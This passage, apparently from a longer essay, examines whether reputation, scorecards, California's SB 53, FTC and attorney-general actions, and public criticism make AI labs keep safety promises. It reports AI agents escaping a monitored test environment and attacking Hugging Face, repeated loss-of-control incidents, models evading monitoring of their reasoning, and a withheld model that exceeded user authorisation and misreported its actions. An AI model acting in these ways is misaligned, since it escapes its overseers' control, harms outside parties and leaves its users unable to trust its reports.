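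Press criticism may have led Google to publish the model card sooner, but Google gave another explanation for the timing of the longer report. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that the company publishes one technical report per model family, after the models become generally available. Google declared Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available in mid-June, so the report was on time by that rule.

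The rule benefits Google by letting it decide when its duty to publish begins. People could start using the model in March, and anyone who wanted to misuse it could try to while it was still labeled a preview. The White House commitments that Google signed also covered any model more powerful than the industry's current frontier. Transformer described Gemini 2.5 Pro as, by many accounts, the world's best model, which would put it within that scope.

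Google also changed its wording while people waited. In the April model card, it announced regular reports on dangerous-capability tests, "including one coming soon". In the version updated on May 9, it replaced that announcement with a sentence about occasional updates to model cards. Google may have moved the test results to other documents, but critics watching for the technical report could easily have missed the change.

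For the next major release, Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card dated November 18, 2025, the day the model came out. The earlier embarrassment could explain the improvement, but so could the European rules on general-purpose models, which took effect in August, or California's law, which passed in September.

The other case of 2025 was Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9 with no account of its safety testing. Researchers at two rival labs objected publicly within about a week. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese lab DeepSeek usually publish such information. Both Futurism and Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, so xAI may have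 run tests without publishing them. It released a model card dated August 20, six weeks after the launch.

Both critics worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged. Investors in the trust games discounted messages from rivals, but the discount should be smaller here because readers could look for the missing document themselves. Still, the rivals had lapses of their own. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that spring without a system card, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model. Criticising another company is also much less risky for a lab researcher than criticising their own employer.

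xAI had never signed the White House commitments, so its critics mostly accused it of breaking with normal practice. That kind of charge can reach labs that have promised very little. But it works only if the lab wants to be seen as a normal member of the group.

Both companies published a document within weeks of the complaints. We can't tell whether the complaints caused this, because we don't know when the companies would have published otherwise. In early April, everyone could agree that the Gemini model card was missing, but once Google had published six pages, people had to argue about how much detail a safety report needs, and Google could deny that it had broken any promise.

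### Turning complaints into a record

People can easily forget complaints about a single model by the next launch. Several projects have tried to keep a lasting record, and such a record could work like the running scores that helped Schmid's simulated players tolerate isolated mistakes.

AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, had a scorecard for labs and a separate page listing their commitments. Stein-Perlman argued that labs should announce good practices as well as adopt them. An announcement makes the lab more likely to follow through, earns it credit and encourages others to do the same. A list of past commitments also makes it harder for a lab to drop one quietly.

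But the site's last update was on September 15, 2025, before California's law took effect and before any 2026 models came out. A record that depends on one person can go out of date when that person turns to other work.

Wang and colleagues studied the White House commitments more systematically. They looked for evidence only in documents the companies had released, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They reasoned that scoring missing evidence as zero was fair because each company controlled what it published.

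OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Companies have a commercial reason to advertise a model's abilities, so reporting them is weak evidence that a company keeps its promises.

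Two members of the team scored every company separately on every indicator, then discussed their disagreements with the others. They had agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%. This gives a rough idea of the assessment error in judging labs from documents. If two raters are equally reliable and make mistakes independently, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. With an error rate of ε, the chance of that is

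2ε(1 − ε)

Setting this equal to the 24.4% of scores on which the raters disagreed gives an error of about 14%. That is higher than the 10% in the less favourable examples of how much gossip a community needs, even though these raters had a detailed rubric and had to support each score with a quotation. The estimate is rough because some commitments, such as "protecting children", were so vague that they may have had no correct score.

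The paper is also inconsistent about Palantir's score for securing model weights. The text lists Palantir among the companies with no points, but the table of scores gives it full marks. The average score on that commitment is 17% if the text is right and 23% if the table is right.

Scoring companies on paperwork can hide what they do. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum's members may well have been more careful, but they were also large companies with staff to write reports, and members of Responsible Care had many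 good practices on paper too.

The Future of Life Institute's newest *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, relies more on expert judgement. The institute's staff collected evidence about nine companies on 37 indicators, using public sources up to June 3 and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and could decide which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

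| Company | White House study, evidence to end of 2024 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | D | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D | D− (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D− | D− (0.87) | No |
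| xAI | Did not sign | D | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | D | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

The index grades both documents and conduct. The experts grade safety frameworks on what companies have written. They grade current harms on how models perform on outside benchmarks and how companies responded to serious incidents. They are supposed to grade risk assessment on the tests companies actually ran, but most of the evidence about those tests comes from the companies' own system cards. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are true, so a lab that invented a test result could get a better grade than one that admitted it had not run the test.

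Missing information also affects the two projects differently. The institute chose indicators for which it could find meaningful evidence, so it does not grade how much companies invest in protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues scored weight security and gave most companies zero. Neither method shows whether a secretive company protects its weights well.

Some indicators have little to do with whether a company keeps its promises. One of the ten for information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could keep every promise and still lose credit for disagreeing with the statement.

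Companies have responded to the index, mostly by changing what they disclose. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) suggested ways for each company to raise its score with fairly little effort. It advised Anthropic, for example, to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. In December, Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part in the survey. The institute called their participation a win for transparency. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had taken part in 2025, did not.

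Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But the institute notes that Meta and four other companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The threat of fines for having no framework is reason enough for a company to write one, even without a bad grade. During the same period, the four highest-ranked companies weakened earlier promises to pause development, a retreat reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

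Scorecards are also slow. The institute finished scoring its summer 2025 edition in early July, just too soon to include Grok 4. Customers who wanted to know about that model in its first weeks had to rely on journalists and people like Barak and Marks.

### California makes publication a duty

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, release a transparency report with each new frontier model, and avoid misleading the public about their compliance. The law also protects whistleblowers.

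A California State Assembly analysis of the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

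Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). These reports go to officials, so outside researchers do not automatically get to read them.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company that breaks its plan now breaks the law, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. A watchdog group can read the documents, describe an apparent violation and hope the attorney general acts.

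In February 2026, a few weeks after California's AI safety law took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the complaint. OpenAI had rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, "High" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to be rated that high. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards at that level, in case a model deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI seemed to have released the model without them.

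OpenAI replied that its own wording was ambiguous. It explained in the system card that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but conceded that it had no definitive test for it and had relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. (Encode's president is one of the seven experts who grade companies for the AI Safety Index, so the critics of labs do not always form their opinions separately.)

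The dispute therefore stalled at the third step, agreement. OpenAI was better placed to know what it meant, but it offered the clarification in the same document that announced the release. A rule gives outsiders little protection if the company can explain it when it is about to apply it. The attorney general's office would not confirm whether it was investigating, so outsiders could not tell whether the complaint had moved the case closer to a penalty.

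### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to cover its legal duties, deals with four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence elections
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model

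OpenAI defined three tiers of increasing danger for most of these risks. In September, the Midas Project complained that the company had released three models without publishing a tier for any of the four risks. The models were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Forlini reports that their system cards had no sections for the four risks.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law and repeated that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under that older framework and rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

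The complaint is stronger for some risks than for others. OpenAI's description of a Tier 3 cyber risk includes a model that can attack well-defended targets without human help, which is close to what "Critical" means in the Preparedness Framework. A reader could therefore work out roughly where Astra stood. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and does not describe three separate tiers, so it is hard to say what the company should have published.

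Loss of control is more serious, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it. In the safety overview published with Astra, OpenAI did report that models of this class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers instructed them to. OpenAI's description of Tier 2 includes this ability. Readers therefore had some of the evidence but not OpenAI's conclusion about how serious the danger was.

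The framework gives OpenAI two possible defences, though neither appears in the statements Forlini quotes. First, OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Second, it promised to publish "details" of its assessments at launch, in system cards or elsewhere, but did not expressly promise to name the tier. On a narrow reading, it could assign a tier privately, publish some test results and keep its word.

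The Midas Project's reading fits the purpose of the law better. If OpenAI doesn't publish a tier, outsiders can't tell whether it reached a conclusion or if its safeguards match that conclusion. But a court would have to decide how much the qualifying words allow. In February, OpenAI was caught out by a fairly definite rule in a document it wrote mainly for its own use, whereas the framework it wrote for regulators leaves more room for judgement. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, and other labs' lawyers can learn that from OpenAI's difficulties.

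### When investigators ask for the documents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has begun a broader inquiry. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on September 30 that an official had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the outside evaluator METR. Two weeks later, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for information about possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas cover documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026).

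The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could treat a false statement about safeguards much like a false advertising claim, whether or not the statement also appeared in a safety framework. Its demand for internal documents could also reveal what the labs' staff knew, as Shapira argues investigations tend to do.

Consumer law most naturally protects people who bought or used a product because of what the company told them. It is a worse fit for people such as the victims of a cyberattack by someone else's AI model, who may never have seen the company's safety claims. Reputation had the same weakness in the share-price studies.

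California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in mid-November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it tested models in secure environments under close monitoring. In July, hundreds of its AI agents had escaped such an environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Bonta's office says OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, and that the company had failed to follow its own policies. A court has yet to rule on these allegations.

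The suit's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, and its opening allegations concern the escaped agents rather than the missing tiers. The Midas Project had been complaining about OpenAI's paperwork since February, but the state went to court publicly over an attack on another company, which had every reason to notice and report it. The complaints may have made officials more alert, but nothing in the opening allegations suggests that they led to the case.

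According to the attorney general's office, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, an admission that no reader of system cards could have found. The office also says that OpenAI refused to describe all these incidents in detail and answered its subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Even a state with legal powers may therefore need staff, victims or outside researchers to tell it what to look for.

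The state's lawyers also used researchers' public statements. To show how serious the danger was, they quoted a warning from current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The warning carried no penalty for OpenAI by itself, but it became part of a case that could lead to one. The case also made the figure of 80 incidents public, so researchers can now ask about it.

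OpenAI has argued that publication is not enough. In August, a month after the attack, it asked California to require companies to strengthen security and monitor models for dangerous behaviour during development. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, though The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that it had since supported stronger versions in New York and Illinois. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find them harder to afford.

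Such a rule would require more of labs than SB 53 does, but outsiders couldn't check it by looking for a missing document.

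## Promises that cost labs money or time

A lab can publish a promised report with a few weeks of staff time. Keeping a promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research, or to stop training a model, could cost the lab billions of dollars or make it lose its lead over rivals. The lab gains more by breaking such a promise, so a bad reputation has to hurt it more to deter it. Outsiders also find the breach harder to see.

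A criticized lab can change what it says, for example by rewriting a policy or admitting a mistake, or what it does, for example by delaying a model. Changing what it says takes much less money and time, but doesn't by itself make anyone safer.

### The KAIST boycott

In one earlier case, researchers threatened a university with a specific sanction and got what they asked for. In February 2018, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) opened a centre for AI and national defence with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. A Korean newspaper reported that the centre would join a global competition to develop autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, asked KAIST for assurances and did not get them.

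In April, Walsh and more than 50 other researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that assurance within days, and the researchers called off the boycott.

The signatories gave up little, because they could easily work with other universities, while KAIST's standing depended partly on foreign colleagues. They had also said what would end the boycott, so Shin knew how to satisfy them.

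But Shin added that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons. If so, the promise took no money or time to keep, and the boycott cleared up a misunderstanding. KAIST kept the centre, and the boycotters had no right to inspect its work, so it is unclear whether they changed anything beyond KAIST's public statements.

The same tactic would hurt an AI company less than a university. The company employs its own researchers and earns its money from sales, so it depends less on visiting professors.

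### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that was to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI pledged to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI could not train or run products on the team's chips while the team was using them.

The promise covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "so far" in 2023. If the company's compute grew fivefold over those four years, that amount would be only 4% of the new total. Many people remember a bigger promise. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, for instance, describes it as 20% of the company's compute.

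Only insiders could see how many chips the team received. In May 2024, its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. After OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised share.

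The pledge set no yearly schedule, so OpenAI might have intended to provide most of the compute later, but that became harder to believe once the team was gone. OpenAI received some bad press over the episode and lost two respected researchers, one of whom, Leike, joined Anthropic, but it did not rebuild the team.

OpenAI has since reorganised its safety staff several times.

| Date | Team | What happened |
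|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI dissolved it after both leaders left |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness, which studied whether the world was prepared for AI that matches people at most work | OpenAI dissolved it when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | OpenAI disbanded it after 16 months and made its leader "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | Safety systems | OpenAI put safety and research under one executive, and the head of safety systems left |
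| July to August 2026 | Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks | OpenAI divided the work among senior staff and denied that it had disbanded the team |

The dispute over the last of these teams shows that it can be hard to agree on whether a lab has disbanded a team. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story, then added an August 18 update quoting an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

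In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams handle the separate risks. The accounts differ on whether that still counts as a Preparedness team. If a critic says OpenAI "abolished" the team, the company can deny it, and the denial may distract readers from the more useful question of whether anyone can still stop a launch.

OpenAI defends the reorganisation by arguing that safety staff gain influence when they work closely with the people building models. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told employees that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where managers file warnings and forget them. Critics reply that a safety team under a research executive has less independence and less power to delay a product.

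In early August, after the reported split, OpenAI slowed a model whose hacking ability had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. This gives some support to OpenAI's side. If the model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, the delay lasted about a month. OpenAI did not say who made the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the new arrangement worked or whether the old team had already done the important work.

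### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to a unilateral pause.

Anthropic did so openly. It argued in the new policy, as quoted by Futurism, that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It had hoped that governments would bind everyone to similar rules, but they had not.

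This argument is serious, because a pause by one lab might only send its customers to a less careful one. But it applies whenever a lab has a reckless competitor, and labs had those in 2023 too. Whether the original promise was worth keeping depends on how a pause would have affected everyone else. It might have shamed other labs into pausing, alarmed governments into acting, or done neither.

Critics objected for different reasons. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, warned in its newsletter *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* that loosening commitments speeds up AI development, which gives labs a reason to loosen them further. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the policy had been misdirected from the start. According to an article on the institute's site, Khlaaf said Anthropic had worried too much about future catastrophes and too little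 about present harms, and was now dropping a "veneer of safety". Someone who shares Khlaaf's view would not ask Anthropic to restore the old promise.

Rewriting a promise also protects a lab from the charge of breaking it. Suppose Tarn, the invented lab, had announced a new policy that made its outside safety test optional, then skipped the test. It would have saved the same six weeks without lying. Critics could accuse it of lowering its standards, but people could argue for years about whether it had.

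### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

People were still arguing about Anthropic's revision in October, when a leak prompted Nathan Calvin of Encode to ask publicly why anyone should trust the company. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) reports that Anthropic had privately circulated draft legislation to US lawmakers, and that Calvin was unhappy with it.

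Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises Calvin's nine complaints. Four concerned the race to build stronger AI:

- Anthropic had a team designing its own chips.
- It had signed deals for $500 billion of compute.
- Its model Claude led 26% of its AI development tasks.
- It was spending heavily on compute to speed up AI research.

Two concerned Anthropic's policies. The company had dropped the unilateral pause and had written a weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on how it used models internally.

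The other three concerned what Anthropic told people in power. It had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a claim it later walked back. It had said that "you can't do safety from second place". And its draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

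Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the complaints about chips, compute and AI research concerned ordinary business that predated the summer's calls to slow down. He defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better.

Amodei's broader defence was a strategy he calls the "race to the top". He argued that a lab that builds AI responsibly can raise standards across the industry, and that it has far more influence if its models are among the best. On this view, buying more compute is part of the safety plan. But the same reasoning would justify almost any amount of racing, so outsiders need some other way to tell whether the strategy is working.

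He listed things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year at a commercial cost, and argued that they far outweighed Calvin's complaints. He acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. The table gives plausible costs and benefits, most of which Anthropic has not quantified.

| What Anthropic did | What it could lose | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Backed California's SB 53 and other state laws, and published proposals for AI policy | Political support at a time when regulation was unpopular | Rules that also bind its rivals |
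| Put strict safeguards on biological questions | Customers whose harmless questions the model refuses | Less risk of blame for an attack |
| Delayed its Mythos model | Early sales | Less risk of a hacking scandal |
| Clashed with the US Department of War | Government business | Loyalty from staff who agreed with its stand |
| Backed export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China | Chinese revenue | Slower Chinese competitors |
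| Published extensive safety reports | Staff time, and secrets that help critics | Trust from customers and officials |
| Made a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | Part of its owners' wealth | Goodwill before a share sale |

A safety step can be expensive for a lab even if the lab also benefits from it. If Anthropic published its safety reports partly to earn trust, then reputation worked as people hope it will. Mowshowitz accepts that the steps were expensive and calls none of them a nefarious scheme, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to act.

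The list is better evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up money or time than that researchers have power over it. The company took most of these steps under its own plan, not as concessions to critics. They also don't show that it would pause if pausing meant losing its lead, a promise it had dropped.

Amodei, a chief executive, answered Calvin's criticism publicly and in detail, and admitted mistakes. That is more than most critics of large companies get. But Amodei did not offer to restore the commitment to pause.

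### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress.

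The signatories did not ask their employers to do anything. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, as saying they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party to help enforce it, rather than a pause now.

The employees' bosses largely agreed with the letter. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because the labs and their staff seem to have wanted the same thing from the government, the letter is weak evidence that employees can discipline a lab.

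Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of signatures on the first evening, using staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The count was taken within hours of publication, and the totals include people in jobs far from research, so the low shares do not mean that everyone else disagreed. The differences between companies are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff may worry more about AI, or they may have felt safer signing the letter because their chief executive had signed it.

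The organisers seem to have won broad support by asking for little. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" a danger that could destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language but thought that fewer people would have signed it. The letter made it publicly clear that many people who build AI want a way to slow it down, but it contained no commitment that anyone could later accuse a lab of breaking.

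OpenAI did change its conduct that summer. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause some training, and in August OpenAI described the large training run it was holding back. The attack explains these decisions better than the letter does, because OpenAI had just lost control of its agents and faced questions from politicians and police.

### A resignation heard by 100 million people

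On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people had seen his posts by the next morning, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, which has close ties to people who work on AI safety, had largely escaped this kind of public rebuke until then.

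Speaking out also cost Coxon money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he quit two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest. The engineer at Tarn had a reason to keep quiet because he had shares to protect, but Coxon had given his up. His sacrifice makes it easier to believe that he meant what he wrote, though it can't show that he was right about how dangerous the technology is.

Two of Coxon's former colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one of them, Evan Hubinger, replied that he and others there did worry about AI killing everyone. Coxon thus had part of his story confirmed by the lab's own staff, and few outside critics can get that kind of confirmation.

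But Coxon's main complaint was that the labs were racing, and Anthropic could dispute that without denying any fact he stated. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company said it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its Responsible Scaling Policy as a guide to when it should slow down or strengthen protections. Since February, however, that policy had not committed the company to pausing alone.

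Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Within days, Amodei and Altman were calling for the industry to slow down (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). Elon Musk also supported a slowdown (Ingham, 2026, *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*).

Coxon may have affected the timing of these calls, which came soon afterwards. But the chief executives were repeating a position they already held, to a public that was now paying attention. In June, Anthropic had proposed a globally coordinated way to pause, and by late July Altman had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

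That position can be sincere even if the labs keep racing. Tarn and a rival might both prefer a joint slowdown and still be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does better by racing no matter what the other does. Tarn gives up nothing by calling for one until the rival accepts, so outsiders can learn little from the call alone about what Tarn would do.

OpenAI also postponed its public offering into 2027. This probably had a real cost, but a company can delay selling shares without delaying any model. OpenAI also had other reasons to wait. According to The Next Web, 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation into the company shortly after it filed confidentially to list its shares.

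### OpenAI holds back a model

At the end of September, OpenAI halted the release of a new model because it had not met the company's safety standards. The model had problems staying within what users had authorised and telling them accurately what it had done. A lab that stops a launch gives up revenue and time.

The Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, published *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the halt great news but wanted independent oversight, because outsiders could not see how OpenAI had reached its decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone would debate the halt, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model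 was to cause harm.

Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the news as one small step and called for regulation. He was more sceptical about the chief executives' speeches, saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

The case counts in OpenAI's favour because the company announced the pause itself. After the dispute over the Preparedness team, The Next Web had proposed watching whether OpenAI would announce its next pause or someone else would discover it.

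Researchers' talk may have helped by making a bad launch more embarrassing, but OpenAI had stronger reasons to stop. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions could delete a customer's files or send the wrong payment. Judging by the British share-price data, companies lose most when they harm their customers. OpenAI was also under investigation, and its agents' attack on Hugging Face had shown what happens when a model exceeds its limits. The halt therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a model that served its customers well and endangered only other people.

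### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public. They urged people to reject what they called its reckless attempt to amass power.

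Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the organisers' three charges:

- Anthropic warned about AI that improves itself while presenting the same ability to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The February change is documented. The accusation about lobbying conflicts with Amodei's claim that Anthropic wanted a stronger SB 53 than California passed, though both could be true if the lobbying concerned other bills.

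More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Nobel laureates, Fields medallists, open-source developers, campaigners for a pause and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People who disagree this much are unlikely to share a single hidden motive. The signatures show how widely the opinion has spread, but they add little evidence for it, because everyone signed the same text and a novelist or a mathematician knows no more about Anthropic's safeguards than other readers of the news.

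Some signatories also had ties to competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had answered critics of Grok 4 in 2025 as an adviser to xAI. Others came from groups that monitor every lab, including Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The institute's own index had ranked Anthropic first in July with a C+, which is compatible with thinking that Anthropic is still not safe.

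In the KAIST letter, Walsh's group named an action, a person who could take it and a penalty that would end when he did. The MisAnthropic signatories did not promise to withhold anything or say what Anthropic would have to do to satisfy them. If Anthropic had responded the next day by restoring its commitment to pause, it would not have known whether any signatory would withdraw.

### How the share sale went

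Anthropic (2026) announced on November 10 that it expected to sell shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold them at $83. The first trade was at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed just above $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

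Investors did not abandon Anthropic, but it is much harder to say whether the statement cost the company anything. The event-study method requires a record of how a share normally moves, and these shares had never traded. A first-day rise is also common. New US shares have gained nearly a fifth on average on their first day since 1980, according to the economist Jay Ritter.

The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. British firms that wronged their customers or investors lost 2.31% of their value to damaged reputations, which for Anthropic would be about $35 billion. A loss of that size could easily have gone unnoticed, because the share price fell by 13% between the first trade and the close without any obvious new scandal.

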